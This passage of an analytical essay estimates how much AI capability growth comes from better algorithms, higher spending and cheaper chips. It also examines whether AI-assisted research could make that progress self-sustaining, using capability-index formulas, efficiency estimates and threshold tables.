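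A slowdown in spending would take time to affect AI progress. One reader of Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its old rate. On that view, the effects of a slowdown in computation by 2029 would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032.

### What hardware history leaves out

An AI model can improve without any extra computation if researchers find better algorithms or training data. The usual measure of this is how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. To estimate it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to compare models that had taken different tests. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

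score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks put the models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

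C = k · ln(F) + b

The constant k is the gain from more computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so k can be estimated by comparing those of different sizes. It averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. For frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

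The estimates vary too widely to support a precise forecast. The full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold annual fall, and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. Other estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues include threefold for pre-training and 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole training process.

They are still useful for judging how much chips matter. In the equation for C, a yearly increase in computation by a factor x adds k · ln(x) to capability. Higher spending multiplies computation by 3.5 a year and better price-performance by 1.49, which gives:

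| Source of progress | Gain in capability per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | 0.30 | 52% |
| Higher spending on training | 0.21 | 37% |
| Cheaper computation | 0.07 | 12% |

The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier. The share from cheaper computation stays between 8% and 14% when the values for each Llama family are used separately. If spending stopped growing but algorithms kept improving as before, capability would still rise at nearly two-thirds of the old rate. A ceiling on chip progress would slow that rise even less in the short run.

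But algorithms probably would not improve as before, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing on the final training runs of its models, and most of the rest went on experiments. Many improvements also work best in very large models. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite put algorithmic progress in pre-training at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point, that algorithmic progress of this kind gives a larger multiplier to models with more computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

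capability = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers obtain more computation. The true relationship is surely less strict, but it shows why the 52% in the table may not survive a halt in spending.

AI progress also sped up when computation was hardly getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues found that the capability frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, so a sudden fall in prices cannot have caused the change. In simulations with no real acceleration, their method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, but the Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar change. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, its frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without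 reasoning. This supports the optimists' claim that a new method can arrive when an old one slows, although the new method here was a way of training and using models, not a new device.

*The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls fivefold to tenfold a year. After removing the fall in hardware prices, it attributes about a threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms. This estimate uses models that anyone may download and run, because competition keeps their prices near the cost of the hardware. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. At these rates, if a frontier model costs $100 to run on a set of tasks today, a buyer could get the same results for $10 to $20 next year, but running the new frontier model would cost $300 to $1,800.

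On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, roughly half of the measured progress came with higher running costs, so someone with a fixed budget saw AI improve at about half the measured rate. This again supports those who stress funding, since part of what looks like better technology is higher spending on each answer.

Software can also get more out of the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The growth in computing capacity leaves a factor of almost 1.8 unexplained.

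### Whether AI could restore a slowing trend

If AI systems can do research, they could find better algorithms and design better chips, and the improved AI could then do still more research. Cunningham and colleagues examined when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computation stay constant. Their condition is

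R · E · G > 1

R, the return to research, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. E is the proportional rise in research effort that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index produces. G is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

They estimated R at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They took G to be 6.5, assuming that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in computation. E must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make research about 15% more productive.

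Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. The researchers think even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overrate such gains and human work is only one part of research. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

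That conclusion depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If research effort triples each year, R equals the logarithm of the yearly algorithmic gain divided by ln(3), and the threshold changes as follows:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues, the estimated 9% would be at the threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. We cannot tell from the present data whether the loop has crossed the threshold, though the 9% is probably too high, which makes it more likely that it has not.

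A weaker loop would still help. With the estimates above, R · E · G is about 0.56, so each improvement leads to another about 56% as large, and so on. The series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3 times the original improvement. If AI had only doubled research productivity over those 16 points, which is closer to what METR found in a survey of technical workers, the multiplier would be 1.4. In either case, somebody has to keep supplying more researchers or more computation, because each further gain is smaller than the last.

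The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Amdahl's law applies to research too: if a training process has two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI eliminated all the computation in one step but couldn't improve the other, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. AI is likely to help most where a computer can check the result quickly, as with making a program run faster, and least where a researcher has to train a large model to learn whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider rapid progress in narrow skills such as coding and mathematics more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

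More capable AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips and data, another feedback loop that optimists see in every general-purpose technology. This loop has clearly worked for the leading AI companies so far, but it depends on customers finding enough valuable uses. People who emphasize funding can therefore accept that it exists without expecting it to last forever.

There is much less evidence that AI can speed up chips themselves. In *Rosetta* (2026), AI agents read 12 influential papers on computer architecture and wrote mathematical models that predict how the designs perform. An independent expert checked the results. Such models let engineers compare designs before running slow simulations, but predicting a chip's performance is only a small part of making it. Even a much better design must still be manufactured. A major factory upgrade takes about two years, roughly as long as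 building a large data centre, while software improvements can reach users within weeks.

AI could still ease the shortage of ideas in chip research. The research effort needed to keep density doubling on schedule rose between fourfold and 18-fold over 43 years, or about 3% to 7% a year. If AI doubled the effective number of chip researchers, it would offset ten to twenty years of that increase. It would not make the factories cheaper or raise the physical limits of silicon transistors, so the industry might reach those limits sooner. To get past those limits, AI would have to help invent a replacement that manufacturers could afford to make, and no result from 2026 comes close to that.
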